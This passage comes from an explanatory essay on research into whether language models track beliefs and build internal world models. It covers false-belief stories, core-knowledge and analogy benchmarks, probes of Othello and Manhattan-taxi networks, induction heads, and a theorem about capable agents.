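A positive value means that the model favours the garage. Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.60 when David was out, and 0.05 and 0.80 when he was watching. The log-odds are −1 and −4. The model favours the fridge both times, so it gets the first passage wrong. But it favours the fridge less strongly when David hasn't seen the move, so it is sensitive to what he knows. A model can have this sensitivity well before it gets the answers right.

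Rivière and colleagues tested two families of models. The Pythia models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The Olmo2 models had 1, 7 or 13 billion weights and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. All the Pythia models stayed at chance. Only the two larger Olmo2 models rose above it, and only late in the main phase of training. A model apparently needed both size and orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

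The researchers also tested whether the models could follow the scene. They gave each passage four new endings. For the wine story, the model would have to say where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it to the fridge. In Olmo2 13b, the answers about places improved before the answers about beliefs and generally stayed ahead of them. We would expect this of a reader who keeps track of the scene and uses it to work out what David believes.

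Other results don't fit this picture. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, Olmo2 13b favoured Marta over David throughout training. It did well when asked who had moved the wine to the fridge, but the correct answer to that question is Marta, so a preference for Marta could explain the success.

The strangest result came from changing the name in the last sentence to Marta. She moved the wine herself, so she must know it is in the fridge. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", Olmo2 13b favoured the garage. The only other model to make this mistake was the smallest Pythia, which has nearly a thousand times fewer weights. Olmo2 13b also leaned towards the garage for Marta when David had been out, as if she shared his ignorance.

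A reader who works out David's belief from what David saw should find Marta's belief easier to work out. The model may instead have learned to associate "while David is gone" with the old location, whoever the last sentence is about. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds. They used only one set of passages, and other false belief tasks might give different results.

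### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 models whose weights anyone can download. They searched the training text of the OLMo models and did not find the stories there. The table below covers four OLMo 2 models at the end of the main phase of training. I converted their accuracy figures to show how often each model chose the original location, which is the garage in the wine story.

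| Model | "Thinks", David out | "Thinks", David watching | "Goes to get", David out | "Goes to get", David watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The 13B model scored 94% on the classic test, in the first column, while adults got 83% of the false belief passages right. But the model also chose the garage 81% of the time when David had watched the wine being moved out of it, so what David saw made a difference of only 13 points. The word "thinks" accounted for most of the model's choices of the garage, which the classic test alone would not have shown.

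With the wording "goes to get", what David saw changed the result by 2 points in the smallest model, 4 in the next, 44 in the third and 58 in the largest. This is the best evidence here for the defenders of these models, because neither the word "thinks" nor the order of the places can explain it. However, the models could still be relying on a learned link between David's absence and the old location.

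The effect of "thinks" may come from how people use the word. Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone, because otherwise you would say "knows". A model trained on such sentences could learn that "thinks" often precedes a mistake. To test whether the word causes the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the difference in one model's internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same passages. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it processed "goes to get" passages. This made the model choose the old location more often, so its accuracy rose when David had been out and fell when he had been watching.

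Trott and colleagues compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people who had each completed one passage. Like the models, people chose the old location more often after "thinks", and the size of this effect was about average for the models. However, what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models, and only 14 of the 41 models showed a statistically reliable effect. People got 82.7% of the passages right, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average model. Guessing would give 50%.

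The text that models learn from could account for one human tendency but not fully for the other. The sample left out the strongest closed models, which might do better. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights, so the gap between models and people may not be permanent.

The effect of increasing a model's size does not look much like child development, though. Young children find it easier to predict what David will do when he has seen the move. Across the 17 models, larger ones did better when he had not seen it and worse when he had. Adults also do slightly worse when he has seen it, but the difference is much smaller than in the models. Extra training meant to improve reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy but also made their answers depend more on whether the sentence contained "thinks".

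### Core knowledge

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue that models have trouble with simple tests because they learned things in the wrong order. They contrast the "scaling up" of models with the "growing up" of children, who they say build complex abilities on top of the core knowledge that Spelke describes. Models can solve hard mathematical problems but fail at counting. Luo and colleagues argue that models are unreliable at complex tasks because they lack the simple abilities underneath, and they propose training models on large amounts of artificial data based on experiments with children.

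They admit that this explanation requires models to resemble people enough for the same foundations to matter. Multiple realizability is a problem for this assumption, and they don't claim to have solved it.

Their main evidence comes from *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which all three of them co-wrote. The paper reports tests of 230 models on 12 concepts, using 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. In one kind of question, somebody hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the concepts.

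| Concept | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects still exist when out of sight | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| How objects move and interact | 92 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| What another person can see | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| What another person wants | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| How machines work | 88 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| Average of all twelve | 87 | 69 | 75 | 68 |

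GPT-4o and o1 match or beat people at using tools and recognising what others want, but they are far worse than people at reasoning about hidden objects and judging what others can see. Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities children acquire late and badly on those they acquire early. Increasing a model's size improved most of the early abilities less than the late ones, and larger models were worse at judging what another person can see.

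The pattern does not hold for every model. QVQ-72B, an open-weight model trained to reason, is nearly as good as people at judging what someone can see but very poor at judging what someone wants. Several other open-weight models show the same reversal.

The conclusion also depends on how the researchers sorted the concepts. They drew on Piaget's stages and put the understanding of intentions in the last one. But five-month-old infants can already pass some experiments on goals, according to Kosoy and colleagues, and Spelke includes agents in her account of core knowledge. If we moved intentions to the early group, GPT-4o would have one of the early abilities it is supposed to lack.

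The questions seem to measure other things as well. People got only 72% right on how categories contain one another and 76% on spatial relations, though they presumably understand both. The models' accuracy rose by more than 6% when the researchers put a short description of the relevant concept before each question. If a reminder helps that much, some of the failures were probably failures of performance, of the sort Hu and Frank describe.

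In a smaller but more informative experiment, the same team altered the pictures for 45 of the questions so that the opposite answer became correct. For example, a model might have learned to say that a straight bridge only seems to get narrower in the distance, so the altered picture could show a bridge that really does get narrower. A model that understands the concept should get both versions right. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they recognised a familiar kind of question. Others did the reverse. Most models scored above chance on both versions, but almost none matched people in doing equally well on both.

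The newest of these models date from spring 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are weak evidence about what today's best systems can do. The paired pictures are still a good way to test those systems.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave adults, children aged seven to nine and four older language models puzzles such as "If `a b` changes to `a c`, what should `g h` change to?" Most people answer `g i`. Stevenson and colleagues then repeated the puzzles with the Greek alphabet and with an invented alphabet of symbols beginning `* @ % ! ^ #`. Everyone could see the alphabet in order. In the symbol alphabet, `* @` changes to `* %` because `%` comes after `@`.

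| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored well above the children on the Latin alphabet. But the children did as well with symbols they had never used as an alphabet as they did with Latin letters, while every model did worse. This is much stronger evidence of a difference between children and models than a single score would be, because it compares each group with its own performance on the Latin alphabet.

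Stevenson and colleagues also checked whether the models had the skills the puzzles require. They gave the models each alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama had trouble with this in the symbol alphabet, which could explain its poor score there. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell from 68% to 46%. It could find the next symbol when asked, but often failed to use that skill in an analogy.

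The conditions may have made the task harder for the models. The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to work through the steps, while a child could run a finger along the list. Webb and others found that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet by writing and running a program to count the positions. Stevenson and colleagues cite this finding and point out that children don't solve the puzzles this way. This difference in mechanism doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of an ordered list, because a program that finds the next symbol has to represent the order somehow.

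### When the order of learning helps

Checking for prerequisites is probably the most useful method researchers can borrow from developmental psychology. If a model passes a test for a concept but lacks an ability that the concept requires, it has probably passed by other means. Similarly, if a guide directed visitors correctly from the station to the cathedral but didn't know which side of the river the cathedral was on, we would suspect that she had memorised the route.

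A right answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one. To use made-up figures, suppose a model that works out beliefs would get the question about Marta wrong 10% of the time, and one that relies on story patterns 50% of the time. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model works out beliefs from 50% to 17%, while a right answer raises it only to 64%.

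The same applies to timing. OLMo 2 13B learned where the wine was before it learned where David would look, but a model that relied on story patterns might do so too, since the passage states where the wine is. If it had predicted David's behaviour first, we would have good reason to doubt that it was following the scene. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a standard grammar test after 0.05% of its training text but rose above chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%, so grammar clearly wasn't enough for the task, though it may be necessary.

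A model that seems to lack a prerequisite ability might have it but fail to show it, so the test for that ability also needs to be fair. When Rivière and colleagues reworded their questions about the scene, Olmo2 13b still favoured Marta.

The prerequisite also has to be one that any learner would need. No child or machine can work out what David believes about the wine without keeping track of what he saw. However, although children acquire object permanence long before they understand how machines work, a model that learned about gears from textbooks might never have needed to follow a ball under a cup. Its failure with the cups would be evidence that it lacks an internal model of hidden objects, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one of gears.

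## Measurements inside networks

Olmo2 13b's answers about Marta suggested that it was not working out what she had seen, but they could not show what it was doing instead. Researchers can investigate this with two methods that do not depend on a theory of child development. They can read a network's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information, or they can change that activity and see how this affects the output.

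### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain their criteria with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera photographs the living room, a network processes the picture, and the network's output drives the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple calculation on its internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan. Let w be the state of the room, α(w) the picture, f₁ the part of the network that turns the picture into internal activity, g the simple calculation, and φ(w) the true position on the plan. Then

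g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

If g could be of any complexity, it might work out the position itself, and we would credit the network with a computation that g had done. So g is usually a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activity. Three more conditions rule out some trivial cases that remain.

| Condition | What it requires | Trivial case it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple calculation gives the same result from the input | The input already contained the model |
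| Emergent | No equally simple calculation gives it from the output | The task was to report that very thing |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on it | The network never uses it |

The first condition is easy to overlook. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography and social relations. Probes have found geographic features in the activity of language models, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the models learned these features.

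In 2017, Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. When the researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote unfavourable text. This illustrates the causal condition, because the neuron affected what the network wrote as well as tracking sentiment.

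These criteria are stricter than some definitions because good performance is not enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that it had a model of the game. The criteria are also weaker than Craik's, because a network that represents the current state of the world qualifies even if it cannot try out actions in advance. Some networks may also be able to try out actions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that the chess program Leela represents the best moves for later in the game, and that in certain positions its output depends on these representations.

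Real networks meet the criteria only approximately. A network may combine a world model with unrelated shortcuts, or have a world model that works for only some of its inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say the second case is probably the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### The Othello network

The best-known search for a world model began in 2022 with a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

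Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, proceeded in three steps.

1. **Training.** They trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token that named a square, such as C4. The network never saw a board, and nothing told it that C4 is next to C5. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.
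2. **Probing.** They trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of the squares wrong. On the same layer of an untrained network, they got 26.2% wrong.
3. **Intervention.** They changed the activity so that the probe reported a different board, for example with one white disc turned black, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on that board.

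Memorisation cannot explain the first result. The researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

For the third step they used gradient descent, but on the activity x instead of the weights:

x′ = x − η × ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss with the edited board as the correct answer. If the edited board has ten legal moves, the researchers compare these with the network's ten most probable moves, then count the illegal moves among the network's ten and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its activity, compared with 2.68 when they did not. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have memorised what to do (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59).

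A sceptic could object that the probes had a hidden layer of their own, so they may have worked out the board from a record of the moves when the network never did. Probes that only computed weighted sums had error rates above 20% at every layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the reason. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 for black's turn and −1 for white's, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black. No weighted sum can sort the four combinations correctly by colour, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from these two facts, although a probe with a hidden layer can.

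When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed direction to its activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise found that the linear representation affects the predicted moves at certain layers, from about halfway through the network. Such simple probes could hardly have computed the board themselves, so these results mostly answer the sceptic. They also show that looking inside a network for the concepts people use can mislead. People describe the board by colour, and the researchers who looked for colour concluded in 2022 that the network had no simple representation of the board.

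Other objections concern how the network computes its internal board and how much it relies on that board. Nanda and colleagues found that from the middle of the game onwards, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one that completes the board. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares near the end of the game are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

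Researchers who have examined the network's internal workings suspect that it works out the state of the board using many local rules. One neuron, for example, responds when the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other neurons then have to correct it. Such rules can still produce an internal model, because the network represents the board and uses that representation, but they are more likely than a single general rule to fail in unusual positions.

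*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the original method for using 64 separate probes, one per square, which cannot measure whether the network represents the board as a whole. It repeats the test on several kinds of language model using a different method, and reports more direct evidence for the hypothesis.

Researchers have studied how networks represent the rules of the game less than how they represent the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes of the network's activity can tell legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish playing on an occupied square from failing to trap anything or playing out of turn. A simpler detector measures only how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. It ranks an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues have not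 yet changed this activity to see whether the network depends on it, so their results meet the first part of the definition of an internal model but not the second.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Success at predicting the next step can be very poor evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold a thousand discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

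Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride started with the origin and destination, followed by moves such as "N" or "SE". Some networks learned from shortest routes, and others from random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from a network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

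Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks tracked location. Two taxis with the same destination may reach the same corner by different streets, and the same continuations are then open to both. The compression score measures how well the network treats the two alike. The distinction score (strictly, its recall) measures how well the network captures the differences between the continuations open to taxis in different situations. The last two columns give the percentage of routes that were valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

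| Trained on | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 10% of turns replaced | Valid with 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also drew a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets would have to run in impossible directions or pass over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to perfect routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so random errors did not explain the faults in the network's map.

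In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. In 89% of cases, they could use another set of probes to work out where a legal move would lead.

They also tested whether the network uses the map. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from the destination. A second intersection, T, is also one move from the destination, but the correct move from there is different. The researchers subtracted the direction in the network's activity that represents X and added the one that represents T. The network then chose the correct move for T in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time with the directions for random intersections.

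Beckmann and colleagues say that the network gives such bad routes, despite having a good map, because it loses track of its location. It has to represent about 4,500 intersections as directions in activity made up of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap. An intersection's direction is on average 48° from its nearest neighbour's, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.67. If the network marks the correct intersection with a strength of 1, the neighbour registers 0.67, and noise of 0.33 makes the two look the same. At half that strength, noise of 0.17 is enough. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the mark weakens and the noise increases.

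When the researchers strengthened the correct mark after every move, the share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still far from perfect, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The two teams partly disagree about what counts as having the map. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the map only if it allows exactly the routes that the real streets allow, and this one does not. Under the definition of an internal model as something represented and used, the network has one but sometimes misapplies it, just as a guide who knows a town can still lose track of which corner she is on.

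The reply does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections reliably and few of their edits worked. So a network can find the shortest route almost every time with hardly any internal map, as long as nobody forces it off that route. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference between two Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated two openings that lead to the same board alike, while the one trained on championship games mostly did not, and failed immediately when they replaced some of its moves.

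In both cases the network that imitated skilled behaviour ended up with the worse model, probably because experts seldom show what happens after a bad move, although the Othello network trained on random games also had far more games to learn from. Lampinen's imitation experiment with the quantities A to E fits this pattern, since the expert there deliberately tried things out. These networks did better when the data covered more of the world, even though a teacher might conclude that children should copy experts.

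### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applied a different test to a network that predicts the orbits of planets very accurately. The researchers gave the network a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with the force of gravity, which is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This network did not, and when the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions of the force, they got a nonsensical one.

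This is strong evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it might still have had an internal model of the planets. Kepler described their orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a network could represent where a planet is and how fast it is moving without representing what pulls on it. The paper also found that networks that did better on this kind of test did better when trained further on related tasks, so the missing law matters if we want to use the network for anything besides predicting orbits.

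### What an analysis of activity can miss

Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, which is one reason the match between language models and brain recordings was hard to interpret. They can also miss information that the network does use, as the probes for black and white discs did.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation Biases* that common ways of analysing a network's activity favour certain kinds of information. When a network uses both a simple and a complicated feature of its input, the simple one tends to account for more of the variation in its activity, even if the network computes both equally well.

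Suppose the simple feature shifts the activity by 4 units either way along one direction, and the complicated one shifts it by 1 unit either way along another. Variance is proportional to the square of the shift, so the simple feature accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, and the complicated one for 6%. A researcher who keeps only the largest source of variation would conclude that the network represents just the simple feature. Yet the output may depend equally on both, because the next layer can multiply the smaller signal by a larger weight.

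This is a particular problem when comparing two learners, because a network and a brain that share only the simple features may still have very similar activity. Earlier work by Lampinen found that features learned first also tend to take up more of the activity. A comparison might therefore mainly reflect what the two learners acquired early.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer can add two such numbers and return a correct encrypted answer, although everything it stores looks like noise to anyone without the key. Networks presumably don't encrypt their activity, but the example proves that a system can use information without any pattern that standard methods would recognise. A failed search for an internal model therefore cannot rule one out. Interventions help because they test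 what the network uses, although researchers still have to guess which part of the activity to change.

### Following structures through training

Researchers can repeat all of these measurements on a series of checkpoints. In one early success, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that let a model continue a sequence it has already met in the same text. For example, if an article contains "Captain Birdwhistle", a name the model has never seen, and "Captain" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Birdwhistle".

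1. In an earlier layer, another attention head has marked each word with the word before it, so "Birdwhistle" carries the information "comes after Captain".
2. When the model reaches the second "Captain", the induction head looks for a word with that mark.
3. It finds "Birdwhistle" and raises the probability that this word comes next.

Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads through the training of models of many sizes. The heads formed quite abruptly, early in training, and the models improved at using context at the same time, measured by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. Models with only one layer did not show this change, as we would expect if an induction head requires two attention heads in different layers. A design change that made induction heads easier to form altered when the improvement came, and switching the heads off in small models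 removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

BabyLM models probably lack induction heads. These heads show that an abrupt stage can have a definite cause inside a network. But an induction head applies a copying rule that works whether or not the model represents anything about the captain, so it is not a world model.

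Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further and interfered with a structure while it was forming. They trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads fairly suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as "keys" and "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are". The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the model's performance on grammar tests improved soon afterwards.

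The order suggests that the links made the grammar possible, but something else might have caused both. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained other copies with an extra term in the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. Constantinescu's team also added a penalty to the loss. Models trained with the attention penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the links are necessary for it. This is far better evidence of a cause than the matching curves of children and networks, which were compared without any intervention. The penalty was fairly blunt, though, because it also blocked information about meaning that the model could get from grammatically related words.

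Suppressing the links only briefly, at the beginning of training, had the opposite effect and produced a better model. The links seem to compete with other useful things the model could learn early on. Theories of child development would not have predicted that keeping a learner from noticing grammar for a short time would help.

Chen's team still used a human idea, the grammatical relations that linguists describe. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, looked for stages without deciding in advance what the network should be learning. They measured how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. If V is the share of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current one, then as ε shrinks

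V ∝ ε^λ

approximately, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with a loss of w², λ is 1/2, and for a loss of w⁴ it is 1/4. If we accept only a hundredth of the previous loss, the range of acceptable weights becomes 10 times narrower in the first case but only about 3.2 times narrower in the second. A higher coefficient means that the network's solution requires more precise weights, so it serves as a measure of complexity.

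The researchers calculated the coefficient for many checkpoints of a small language model and placed the boundaries between stages where the coefficient switched between rising and falling. They examined what had changed only after setting these boundaries. In the first stage, the model learned which word tends to follow which. In the second, it learned longer sequences. It built the first part of its induction heads in the third stage and the rest in the fourth, and changed little in the fifth. Several of the boundaries were not visible in the loss.

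These stages were found in the network itself, without reference to child development, and they resemble the phases that Michaelov and colleagues found in larger models. One weakness of the method is that its theory applies to weights where the loss is level, but in practice the weights are still changing. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, which would normally mean that the network was becoming simpler, and the researchers could not explain why this happened while new structure was forming.

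Beckmann and colleagues tracked how the map itself developed in a version of the random-walk taxi network. The network first learned which moves are legal in different types of place and roughly which direction the destination was in. It learned to tell individual intersections apart reliably only later. At first it grouped intersections that allow the same moves, then it separated those within each group.

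This looks a little like the canary and salmon example, where broad distinctions came before finer ones. But a person new to a city would more likely start with a few landmarks and the streets between them. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the early abilities may have helped the network learn the map. Researchers could test this by suppressing the sense of direction during training, as Chen's team did with grammatical links, and checking whether the map still forms.

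### A theorem about capable agents

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. This argument for world models does not involve looking inside a network.

The proof shows how to extract those predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter lets it choose between two goals. It achieves the first if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, and the second if the door opens more than k times in ten pushes. Each goal requires a different first move, so the experimenter can see which one the robot has chosen.

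If k is 6, the door has only a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times, so a capable robot chooses "more than 6". If k is 7, the chance of opening at most 7 times is 62%, and the robot chooses "at most 7". The experimenter sees the choice change between 6 and 7 and concludes that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes. A longer series of pushes gives a better estimate. By repeating this for every action in every state, the experimenter can reconstruct how the whole environment behaves.

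The theorem makes some strong assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and the rules never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible.

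The better the agent and the longer its goals, the more accurate the predictions must be. The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only goals one step ahead, because it needs to know which action is best now but not how likely each outcome is.

No language model meets these conditions in the real world, where much is hidden and nobody succeeds at every goal. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would not meet them even in its own small world, because it failed as soon as it was forced off its route. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a similar objection to an older theorem, from 1970, that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They think its premises are very unlikely to hold for real neural networks.

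Another limitation is that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent has an internal model of it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every situation and every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, even though nothing in the table represents the door. In practice, the number of possible goals grows so fast with their length that no table could hold them all, so a capable agent of limited size probably needs something more compact. That inference is reasonable, but the theorem does not prove it, and researchers would still have to find the structure and change it.

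The proof depends only on what the agent can do, so it would apply however the agent was trained. It would apply equally to an agent that learned by imitation, one that learned from rewards in a carefully chosen order, and one that an engineer wrote by hand.
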